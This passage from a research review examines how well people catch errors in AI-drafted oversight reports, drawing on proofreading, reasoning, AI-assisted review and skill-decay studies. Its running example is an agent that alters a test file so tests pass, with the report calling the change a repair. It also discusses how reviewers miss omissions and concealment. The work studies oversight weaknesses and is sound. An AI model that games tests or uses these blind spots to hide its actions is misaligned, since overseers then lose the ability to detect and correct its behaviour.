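| Someone else's, not studied | 85.6% | 82.4% | 88.8% | 183 |
| Someone else's, studied | 88.8% | 88.8% | 88.8% | 197 |

The groups ranked as Daneman and Stainton would have predicted. Studying helped people with someone else's essay and slightly hurt them with their own. But the differences in the total catch rate were small, and none was statistically significant. The largest, 6 points between the two groups that had studied, just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The comparison closest to the original, between authors who had not studied their essay and people who had studied someone else's, showed a gap of 3.4 points, where Daneman and Stainton had found 20.

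The eye movements give the theory some support. Among students who had studied, those proofreading their own essay paused on the text 707 times on average, compared with 857 times for those proofreading someone else's. The students with their own essay also finished about half a minute sooner. Students who paused more often tended to catch more errors, though the correlation was weak.

Burgoyne combined four comparisons from the two experiments and found that authors did worse by *d* = 0.11, with a margin of error from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. Authors could therefore still have a moderate disadvantage, but not one as large as the original, at least under these conditions. Given how much scores varied in Burgoyne's second experiment, the original 13-point gap would be a *d* of about 1.1. If the true effect is 0.11, a study would need around 4,300 people to detect it reliably, and the effect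 would hardly matter to a working reviewer.

Burgoyne also tested the students' memory of the essays, so this is one of the few experiments to measure both how well people remember a text and how well they find errors in it. Students who wrote an essay remembered it slightly better than other students remembered an essay they had studied, but they did not catch more errors. Across students, better memory went with slightly worse proofreading, though the correlation (−0.15) was small enough to be chance. Most memory scores were nearly perfect, so the test could not have revealed much of a relationship. Still, the results don't support the idea that remembering one's text better helps one find slips in it.

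### Planted slips and genuine mistakes

In all of these proofreading experiments, the researchers put the errors into people's own essays, so the writers remembered the correct version. A reviewer who misreads the log and writes down the misreading is in a worse position, because their memory of what they meant matches the mistake on the page. These experiments can't show how much harder such errors are to see.

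The same gap affects the finding that familiarity helps proofreaders. Levy's participants read a correct version first, so they could notice that something had changed. Any errors in an AI draft are already there when the reviewer first reads it. Reading the sentence about the repair three times makes it familiar but doesn't give the reviewer a correct version to compare it with. The reviewer has to check it against the log, so familiarity with the log should help more than familiarity with the draft.

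Language models also make few spelling mistakes. According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find misspellings more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, because a misspelling is visible within one word, while the other errors only show when readers connect several words or sentences. Connecting them takes attention and is harder with background noise. Someone reviewing an AI draft therefore mainly has to find the errors that are harder to see.

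### Rejecting one's own argument

An experiment on reasoning came closer to testing people on their own real mistakes. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked whether people judge an argument more strictly when they think it is someone else's. They used a version of the choice-blindness trick, in which experimenters secretly swap a person's answer.

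The researchers gave 237 people recruited online five short logic problems, each with five possible answers, and asked them to explain each choice. Right afterwards, the participants went through the problems again. For each one, they saw their earlier answer alongside an answer and explanation attributed to another participant, and they could change their answer. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and falsely told the participant that they had chosen a different answer.

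Of those who did not notice the switch, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong (66%) than when it had been right (41%).

In a second experiment with 174 people, Trouche and colleagues first had participants answer quickly by intuition, to see what they did while writing an argument for an answer they already had. Participants mostly kept their answers. Among those who later missed the switch, 20% changed a wrong answer at this point and 24% changed a right one, so writing the argument did not help them tell good answers from bad. When they then saw the same argument presented as a stranger's, they rejected it 58% of the time (69% when the answer was wrong and 43% when it was right).

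If a rejected wrong answer counts as a catch and a rejected right answer as a false alarm, participants' sensitivity (d′) was about 0.6 in the first experiment and 0.7 in the second, compared with roughly zero while they were writing. So believing that an argument was someone else's made people better judges of it, but not good ones. They still rejected more than four in ten of their own sound arguments. By comparison, the imaginary reviewer who caught 15 of 20 false claims and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 true ones had a d′ of 2.0.

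Participants may have rejected some of the arguments mainly because they believed they had given a different answer and stuck to it. The switch also helped those whose real answer was wrong, because they saw the right answer labelled as theirs and had only to choose between the two. Reviewers whose reports contain a bad inference rarely have the correct one beside it for comparison.

### The participants who noticed the switch

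When Trouche and colleagues described the switch at the end, 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed it. Some were probably wrong, since only about a third of those who said so in the first experiment could identify the altered problem. The researchers excluded everyone who claimed to have noticed from the main analysis. This was the cautious choice, because the remaining participants almost certainly believed the argument was someone else's.

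But excluding the participants who noticed the switch also removed many of the better reasoners. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the altered problem noticed the switch, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the remaining participants may not have been paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. If so, they may have both written and rejected their arguments carelessly.

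Carelessness alone would not explain why the people who missed the switch rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. On most of the unaltered problems, the people who noticed the switch also rejected other people's bad arguments more often than good ones, so both groups had this ability. The analysis excluded those who noticed, which leaves open whether a careful reasoner would judge their own argument differently under a stranger's name. A conscientious reviewer is probably more like the people who were excluded than those who were kept in.

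### Two opposite predictions for AI drafts

If people criticise other people's arguments better than their own, AI drafting could make reviewers better at catching errors. A reviewer who feels that a report is the AI's work would read its reasoning as someone else's. They would then notice that "the tests passed afterwards" is a poor reason to call a change a repair, since tampering would also make the tests pass.

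The opposite prediction is based on the source tests, in which people who had written up an AI's idea often remembered it a week later as their own. A reviewer who makes this mistake would judge the AI's argument as leniently as people judge their own. They would also be less able to check it. Someone who worked out the repair explanation from the log can compare the sentence with what they saw there, but someone who only believes they worked it out is just as confident and lacks that knowledge.

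Both could be true of the same person, the first on the day they sign the report and the second by the time a colleague questions it.

The prediction that reviewers will read an AI draft more critically depends on their disagreeing with it. Trouche and colleagues argue that disagreeing with a conclusion makes people careful, and that when people agree with it, they check the argument only superficially, even if it is someone else's. In the logic experiments, the supposed stranger always disagreed with the participant. An AI draft usually reaches the same conclusion as the reviewer, particularly if the reviewer told the model what verdict to write up. The reviewer may therefore check the draft only superficially, even if it doesn't feel like their own.

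*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers editing abstracts changed about 63 fewer characters in AI-generated abstracts than in human-written ones. When they did not know the source, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-generated abstracts. The smaller edits do not prove that the researchers missed errors, since the AI-generated abstracts may have needed less work, but they also do not suggest that the researchers checked AI text more carefully.

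There is more direct evidence that people are lenient towards a judgment they mistake for their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, had people estimate the life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimates and let them revise. On one question in the first experiment, which had 99 participants, the researchers attributed an arbitrary number to the participant and presented the participant's real estimate as the other person's. In all four experiments, people leaned towards the number they wrongly believed was theirs. Time pressure did not weaken this tendency, so they probably weren't pausing to invent reasons for the number.

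The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries, in which people combined several forecasts into one. They gave extra weight to forecasts that were their own, and equally to forecasts that the experimenters merely said were theirs. A signature on a report also labels its contents as the signer's own. A reviewer who has forgotten the case and rereads the file will see their own name under the AI's explanation, and may start defending it even without a false memory.

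Labels affect how other readers judge reasoning as well. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Everyone judged comments from the same collection, but the researchers told different groups different things about who had written them. On a 5-point scale, the fallacious comments scored as follows:

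| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

The sound comments scored about the same under every label, 3.84 on average. People who believed a human was mainly responsible were therefore worse at telling good reasoning from bad, not just more generous overall. They also finished about three minutes sooner. People treated unlabelled comments much like those labelled AI, so the difference seems to come from relaxing when they see a human author rather than from extra suspicion of AI.

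The participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished. A colleague who assumes the same of a signed oversight report might check its reasoning less strictly than if the AI's name were on it. Nahar and colleagues did not have people judge their own writing, so we can only guess whether the label would have the same effect on the reviewer who signed the report.

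### Errors that are not on the page

These experiments cover some of the errors in an oversight report much better than others.

| Kind of error | Example in the reviewer's report | Experiments that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The agent repaired the test fire" | Levy; Levy and Begin; Daneman and Stainton; Pilotti and Chodorow; Burgoyne |
| Fact | The report counts one changed test file when there were three | Only the life-expectancy estimates by Trouche and colleagues |
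| Inference | The report calls the change a repair because the tests passed afterwards | The logic problems by Trouche and colleagues; the news comments by Nahar and colleagues |
| Omission | The report does not mention a second changed file | None |

People could find the errors of inference in these experiments by reading the argument closely. That suits a distant critic, who needs only the text. Factual errors are different, because a sentence with the wrong number of files reads as well as one with the right number. The life-expectancy experiments did involve facts, but the participants had no source to check them against, so the researchers measured whose guess people preferred.

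Memory for the evidence should matter most for catching omissions. If the report leaves out the second changed file, nothing in it looks wrong. A reviewer who remembers that part of the log can notice the gap, but a stranger who has only the report cannot, however critically they read.

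## Review experiments: catching errors in AI answers and AI drafts

In most of the proofreading and reasoning experiments, people had only a text to judge. A working reviewer also has the evidence and, increasingly, an AI's interpretation of it. Several recent experiments gave people both and counted the AI errors they caught. These experiments measure performance during the review itself, so they are relevant to automation bias but not to memory.

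### The corrections that disappear with AI help

Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. Many questions resemble oversight work, such as judging whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, a household robot should refuse a plan, or an agent's log shows suspicious behaviour. Others test factual knowledge or reasoning. Three people answered each question alone, three with one form of AI help and three with another, and the researchers took the most common answer in each group.

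In the first form of help, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested up to three candidate answers, with a short reason for each. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence in each one so that people would not simply pick the answer with the highest confidence. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the answers with high confidence and left the rest to the person, who could also change the model's answers.

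People working alone were about as accurate as Sonnet (62.5% and 65.3%), but they made different mistakes. They were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Anyone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. On robot plans that spelled out the objects and actions, for example, people refused 48 unsafe plans that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. The two models' errors also overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's. A person can therefore be a better check on an AI than a second AI with a higher score.

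The candidate answers barely changed people's overall accuracy, which went from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% where Sonnet was wrong. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 questions.

| Correct answers | Sonnet right (653 questions) | Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
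| People with candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |

With help, people gained 48 correct answers where the AI was already right and lost 56 where it was wrong. They corrected 44% fewer of the AI's errors than they did without help. The gains and losses nearly cancel in the total, but the losses matter more for oversight, because the AI could have supplied the 48 gained answers itself and an overseer is there to catch its errors.

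With the subtasks, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would have missed that fall and called the method a success.

The two methods may have done different kinds of harm. We can estimate people's sensitivity (d′), or how well they told the AI's good answers from its bad ones, by counting a person's right answer as a catch when the AI was wrong and their wrong answer as a false alarm when the AI was right. By this measure, sensitivity fell from about 0.4 to 0.2 with the candidate answers. With the subtasks it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5, so people mainly became more willing to agree with the AI.

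### How people came to accept wrong answers

Seeing the right answer among the candidates did not help much. When the model's favourite was wrong but another candidate was correct, only 11% of people who chose one of the candidates picked the correct one on the questions about deceptive messages, and 16% did on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. They did not know which candidate the model favoured, so they were not deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the reasons given for the wrong answer were more persuasive.

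Shi and colleagues describe one example that is close to the running example. An AI trading agent bought shares after several insider tips. In its report to its manager, the agent mentioned the tips and wrote that it had considered them, so the correct answer was that the report was not deceptive. All three people working alone got this right. The three who saw candidate answers read one argument that the agent was hiding its real reason for buying and another that it had partly disclosed that reason. All three called the report deceptive, though they were less confident on average than the people working alone.

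People mostly reviewed pre-filled answers, although the subtasks were supposed to give them the parts of a question that the model was uncertain about. On the questions about cultural knowledge, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions the person had nothing to answer from scratch. In another example, people had to choose between two chatbot replies, and the model's pre-filled answers led them towards the wrong one. Shi and colleagues write that "each step was the model's own preference restated". An AI draft with a heading for each part of a case could have the same effect, because a reviewer who approves five sections in turn may feel that they have made five separate checks.

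Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions do not prove that the help caused the differences. They ran the conditions as separate online studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people at random. People working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe robot plans, compared with 81.2% for people given candidate answers and 84.9% for people given subtasks. But only 11 people made all the unaided judgments on robot plans, so a few careful people could account for much of that difference.

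Shi and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the AI was right in an answer it gave separately, rather than in the advice people saw. On two of the eight sets of questions, the model could search the web when it answered by itself but not when it helped people. This may be why the candidate answers reduced accuracy by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The answers treated as correct were not always reliable either. In one agent log, people seemed to have accepted a wrong answer from the model, but the log did contain the data theft the model had described.

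These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but the pattern is credible. It appeared with two models and two kinds of help, and it resembles the result of the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which wrong advice more than halved the share of dangerous drugs that students caught.

Shi and colleagues tested rules for recovering the lost corrections by choosing, case by case, between the person's answer and the AI's. Across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help, the best rule for each combination scored on average 0.3 points below the person or the AI, whichever was more accurate. On the safety and deception tasks, three of the rules missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. Confidence was a poor guide because the AI often gave the same wrong answer every time the researchers asked.

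### Editing AI-drafted medical reports

When a person edits an AI's draft, any error in it stays in the report unless they correct it. Radiologists have worked from ready-made text for years, so their reports are a good place to test whether people catch such errors.

*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study in which one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half of the reports from the usual template, which describes a normal chest, and half from an AI draft. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and add one to three errors to half of the drafts, such as an invented or omitted finding. An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

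The drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds. The signed reports averaged 0.27 significant errors with AI drafts (about 8 errors in 30 reports) and 0.38 with templates (about 11 in 29), a difference that could easily be chance. A rough calculation from those counts suggests that the true error rate with AI drafts could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7 times the rate with templates, so the pilot can't rule out that the drafts made reports considerably worse or considerably better.

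Acosta and colleagues do not report a catch rate, and the totals are not enough to calculate one. The eight errors may include both planted errors and the readers' own, and a planted error that survived would not have counted if the assessor thought it harmless. The drafting software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which drew the readers' attention to invented findings but not to missing ones. Four of the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

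Readers in both conditions edited existing text, so the study does not show how either kind of draft compares with writing a report from scratch. A template that describes every organ as normal can also lead to errors if the reader forgets to change a line.

### When the AI leaves something out

An AI that wrongly reports nothing unusual seems especially dangerous, because it gives people no claim to check and less reason to search. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly reported nothing unusual, the median radiologist's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. The radiologists were also less likely to look at the cancers and spent less time looking at them.

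Diagnostic Imaging (2026), which appears to report on the same experiment, adds that radiologists coped well when the AI flagged something that was not there. But in the prescribing experiment, a false warning led students to withhold a safe drug in most cases. One possible reason is that false flags do little harm when they are quick to check. A radiologist can settle the question by looking at the marked spot, whereas the students had to look the drug up.

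Written drafts may have the same problem with omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that missing information may be particularly hard for the editing clinician to find. It also shows that editing can be very effective in the right conditions, as when human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, so its errors may be easier to see than a well-written false claim.

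A reviewer who has an AI read a long log and draft the review is in the same position as a radiologist given an all-clear. The draft gives the reviewer no reason to open the parts of the log that it leaves out.

Radiologists may also trust a system more if it starts well. In their mammogram experiment, Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions misled even very experienced readers. Most people who review a model's drafts will have seen many good ones before they meet a bad one, though they may also see far fewer bad ones than those radiologists did. The review raises the concern that fluent, confident language could make automation bias worse, but the experiments it covers did not test this directly.

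### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors also edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, but researchers studying these drafts commonly measure how much the text changed and how long the messages were, rather than whether doctors caught errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In hospital pilots, doctors used few of the drafts and almost always had to edit the ones they used.

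Neither the amount of editing nor the share of replies sent unedited shows whether a reply was correct. A doctor who makes the greeting warmer and shortens the ending has edited the draft heavily, but may have left a wrong dose in the middle. The share sent unedited is informative only when researchers know which drafts contained errors.

In one simulation described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 healthcare professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and readable and about as accurate, and correctly identified 73% of those replies as AI-written. If drafts are usually accurate and pleasant to read, doctors may have little reason to check them closely enough to catch the occasional bad one.

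Catching errors also takes up some of the time that AI drafting saves. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that mistakes in AI drafts can slow doctors down. A busy doctor could avoid this delay by checking less, and the recorded replies would then be faster and have fewer edits.

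### Noticing an error and acting on it

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured separately whether experts noticed an AI's errors and what they did next. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, using a five-point scale. In a second round, they saw an AI's score and reasons for each rating, marked how much they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The experts knew the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

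If clear disagreement counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct scores. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1, compared with 2.0 for the imaginary reviewer who caught 15 of 20 false claims. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. Larger errors were easier to notice, but the experts caught only 55% of even the largest, where the altered score was four points off, the full length of the scale.

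These errors were also relatively fair tests. Dong and colleagues had discarded eight others because the experts disagreed about the right score or because nobody could confirm the error from the video alone. For the same reasons, they might have discarded an AI's claim that an agent was repairing a test rather than hiding a failure.

The experts revised only 21% of their ratings when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own.

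The planted errors still did little damage. Experts revised roughly 66 of 312 ratings after a planted error, and only 17% of those revisions, about 11 ratings, moved towards the false score. The experts had already scored the videos without the AI, so those who noticed an error and kept their original score had usually done the right thing. If they missed an error and changed nothing, their own score also stood.

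When a reviewer edits an AI draft, doing nothing has the opposite result. In the running example, if the reviewer feels uneasy about the word "repair" but leaves it in, they have signed the AI's claim. If people are slow to act on their doubts, they are much safer when they have already recorded their own judgment. Later experiments on drafting test this arrangement directly.

A study of trainee radiologists gives clearer evidence that people can judge correctly and still act on the AI's mistake. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainees put breast images into standard risk categories and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, they changed their recommendation to follow the AI. They paired a wrong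 category with the right recommendation in only 4.3% of evaluations.

Trainees can assign risk categories by applying published criteria to the image, while the recommendation leaves more room for judgment. An oversight report similarly includes a description of the evidence and a conclusion about what to do. A reviewer might correctly record that the agent changed a test file just before the tests passed, but wrongly accept the draft's conclusion that no follow-up is needed. A study that scored only the description would miss that mistake.

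The AI also seemed to help the experts in the video study. On scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. In a biology video, the AI caught an error about when DNA is copied that all 12 experts had missed. But the experts might have improved on a second look without AI, and the researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments. When error was measured against averages of the experts' own first scores instead, it fell by less, 0.08 to 0.10 points.

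The experts also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI. Dong and colleagues take this as independent evidence that the AI helped, but people who all move towards the same source will agree more whether that source is right or wrong. Shi and colleagues' raters came to share more of the AI's mistakes.

### A court assistant that improved accuracy

The strongest favourable result comes from courts. A default judgment is a ruling for the side that sued when the other side has not responded, as often happens when companies sue people over debts. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff have about four minutes to check each debt case against more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted. They found that the court should have refused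 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%, and that 32% contained errors that needed correcting first.

The researchers built an assistant that checks seven requirements, such as whether the case file supports the stated date of the last payment. It first extracts relevant quotations and tables from the file, and the software discards any it can't find in the original documents. The model then writes a recommendation based on the rest. Users can click on a citation to see the page it came from.

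Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with about 88% without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 25.9% less time on each requirement.

Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. When students checked the last payment date, their catch rate rose from 91% to 97% and their false alarm rate fell from about 24% to 13%. When they checked whether the amount requested matched the original complaint, they caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it. For the debtor's address, they caught 12 of 19 with it and 13 without. There were too few defects to show whether the assistant helped students catch more of them in general, but it does not seem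 to have made students much worse at catching them.

Students using the assistant sometimes accepted its wrong recommendations on requirements that students working alone had judged correctly. They still caught most of its mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they were at least slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. Shi and colleagues looked for this combination and mostly did not find it.

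### What made the difference?

The assistant's own accuracy may explain most of it. In Shi and colleagues' data, the candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 7.3 points where the AI was right and lowered it by 16.1 points where it was wrong. With effects of that size, help improves the total only if the AI is right more than about 69% of the time:

7.3 × 0.69 ≈ 16.1 × 0.31

Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, so the total fell slightly. The court assistant was right about 93% of the time on average. At that accuracy, the same gains and losses would raise the total by 5.6 points, close to the 5.3 that Worledge and colleagues observed. The match is partly luck, because the effects are unlikely to be identical in such different tasks. But the calculation shows that a more accurate AI could turn a loss into a gain even if people remained just as likely to follow its mistakes.

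A high average is therefore only partly reassuring for oversight. An AI might describe 93% of agent runs correctly and fail mainly on those where the agent concealed something. Reviewers would then do well overall but badly on the cases that matter most. AI drafts in other fields may not reach 93%. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study of chest X-ray reports in which evaluators found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' reports. When the AI is no more accurate than the person, agreeing with it more often does little to improve accuracy.

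The court's requirements were also easy to check once someone had found the right page. For example, a reviewer could see whether a date was in the file and whether it fell within four years of the lawsuit. The largest time savings came on requirements that required searching many pages for a particular fact. Most of the questions in Shi and colleagues' study couldn't be answered by finding a particular page, because whether a message is deceptive depends on how the reader interprets all of it.

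The citations probably helped too, but the experiment can't show how much because no group used the assistant without them. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier studies had found that people rely less on wrong recommendations when they can check them against evidence. Explanations of how a model reached its answer have a worse record. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read mammograms alone, with AI ratings, and with AI ratings plus heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the ratings by one category, and according to the article's headline, AI can make an error more persuasive. A quotation from a case file can settle a question, but a radiologist shown a heatmap still has to decide whether the highlighted area contains a cancer.

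In the running example, a link to the log would let the reviewer confirm that the agent changed the test file, but not that the change was a repair. A citation next to the word "repair" might make that interpretation look as well supported as the fact that the file changed. Citations also wouldn't help the reviewer notice a second changed file that the draft leaves out.

The students had advantages over court staff, including a checklist and more than twice as much time, and they used the assistant for only one session. Worledge and colleagues expect that people could come to rely on the assistant too much or too little over weeks and months, and are planning a year-long study with the court.

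### Errors at review and errors weeks later

None of these studies tested whether people could tell, weeks later, that a judgment they had signed was wrong. The results are good evidence that wrong AI advice can lead people to correct fewer errors during the review, but they don't show whether a weaker memory of the case leads people to miss more errors later.

A study of the later stage would have to separate the two causes. If a reviewer signs a false claim on the first day and defends it a month later, the later error may only repeat the first. The clearest test would use cases that reviewers had judged reasonably on the evidence available at the time.

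## Skill studies: unaided performance after using automation or AI

A reviewer may miss an error in an old case because they have forgotten the case or because they can no longer judge such cases well. If they have only forgotten, they can reopen the log, reread the change to the test file and judge the case again. Rereading the log will not help a reviewer who has lost the ability to judge, and they will miss similar errors in later cases too.

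Skill decay is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a period without practice. If AI drafting causes it, reviewers could miss more errors even if they remember each case perfectly. Beginners can also lack the skill because AI does so much of the work that they never learn it. Researchers test for both problems by taking the help away and measuring how well people do alone. They have done this with pilots, doctors, programmers and ordinary chatbot users, but not with people who oversee AI systems. How well the findings apply to overseers therefore depends largely on how closely each task resembles reading a log and judging it.

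### Why automation leaves people the hardest work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that automation weakens the people who supervise it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers often saw human operators as unreliable and tried to replace them with automation. The operators kept the tasks the designers could not automate, and they also had to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

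Taking over from automation is harder than ordinary manual work because it happens when something has already gone wrong. The operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Bainbridge writes that experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot in both directions. A formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may perform like an inexperienced one, and may also struggle to tell whether a problem comes from a fault in the process or from their own clumsy corrections.

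Knowledge also fades, because people more easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge argues that people learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who supervised them, and that later generations would not have those skills.

Watching the machine does little to preserve those skills. Even motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge concludes that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the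 least practice.

The argument fits AI oversight only partly, because a reviewer usually has hours to study a finished run, while a plant operator may have minutes or seconds. But if a language model handles the routine runs and passes on only the strange ones, reviewers may lose their sense of what an ordinary run looks like. What they lose should also depend on what the AI does for them. A reviewer who reads each log and has the AI write it up still practises judging, but loses that practice as well if a model also summarises the log.

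Bainbridge drew on examples from industry and did not measure how quickly skills fade. Studies of pilots have done so.

### Pilots can still fly by hand but struggle to navigate

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at the thinking parts of flying, such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

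Airline pilots today rarely go months without flying, but automation does much of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. On average, the pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it along the route.

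Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. The group still flew well by hand. When arriving at an airport, they did not make reliably more errors without the autopilot than with it. They did worst after abandoning a landing, when they strayed from the assigned speed 12 times out of 32 with the flight director on and only twice out of 32 with it off. Lack of practice at flying without aids cannot easily explain that difference.

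The pilots did worse at navigating without the computer. Casner and colleagues had them use radio beacons, which none of them had recently practised. All but one could still tune in to a beacon, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But seven were two or more nautical miles off at the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the permitted altitude. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. The serious mistakes happened when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

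The researchers also secretly disabled the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The table shows the share of pilots who responded in each way.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
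| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not investigate. All five who failed to check another altimeter strayed from their altitude. A reviewer would make a similar mistake if they found a log entry odd but did not open the file it referred to. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar failures.

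About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (0.76).

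Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. If so, reviewers could keep their skills by following an agent's work closely, even when an AI writes the report. But the study had only 16 pilots, too few to settle this, and pilots who are easily distracted may navigate worse for other reasons.

The study also tested the pilots only once and had no comparison group that flew without automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. The experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues did measure a loss, but after a complete break from flying. Both found that thinking skills were the weak point, and a reviewer's job consists almost entirely of using such skills. To follow an agent through a long log, a reviewer must keep track of what it has done, know what it should do next and recognise when something is wrong.

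### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most widely discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI with those done without it in the three months after.

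The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

Budzyń and colleagues warn that other differences between the two periods could have caused the drop. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that longer-term trends, seasonal variation or other changes in the mix of patients might explain it. In 37% of cases, the records did not show why the patient had come. Switching the AI on and off by date does not solve these problems, because the study still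 compares two periods. A comparison with similar centres that had not introduced AI would have shown whether detection rates fell that winter anyway.

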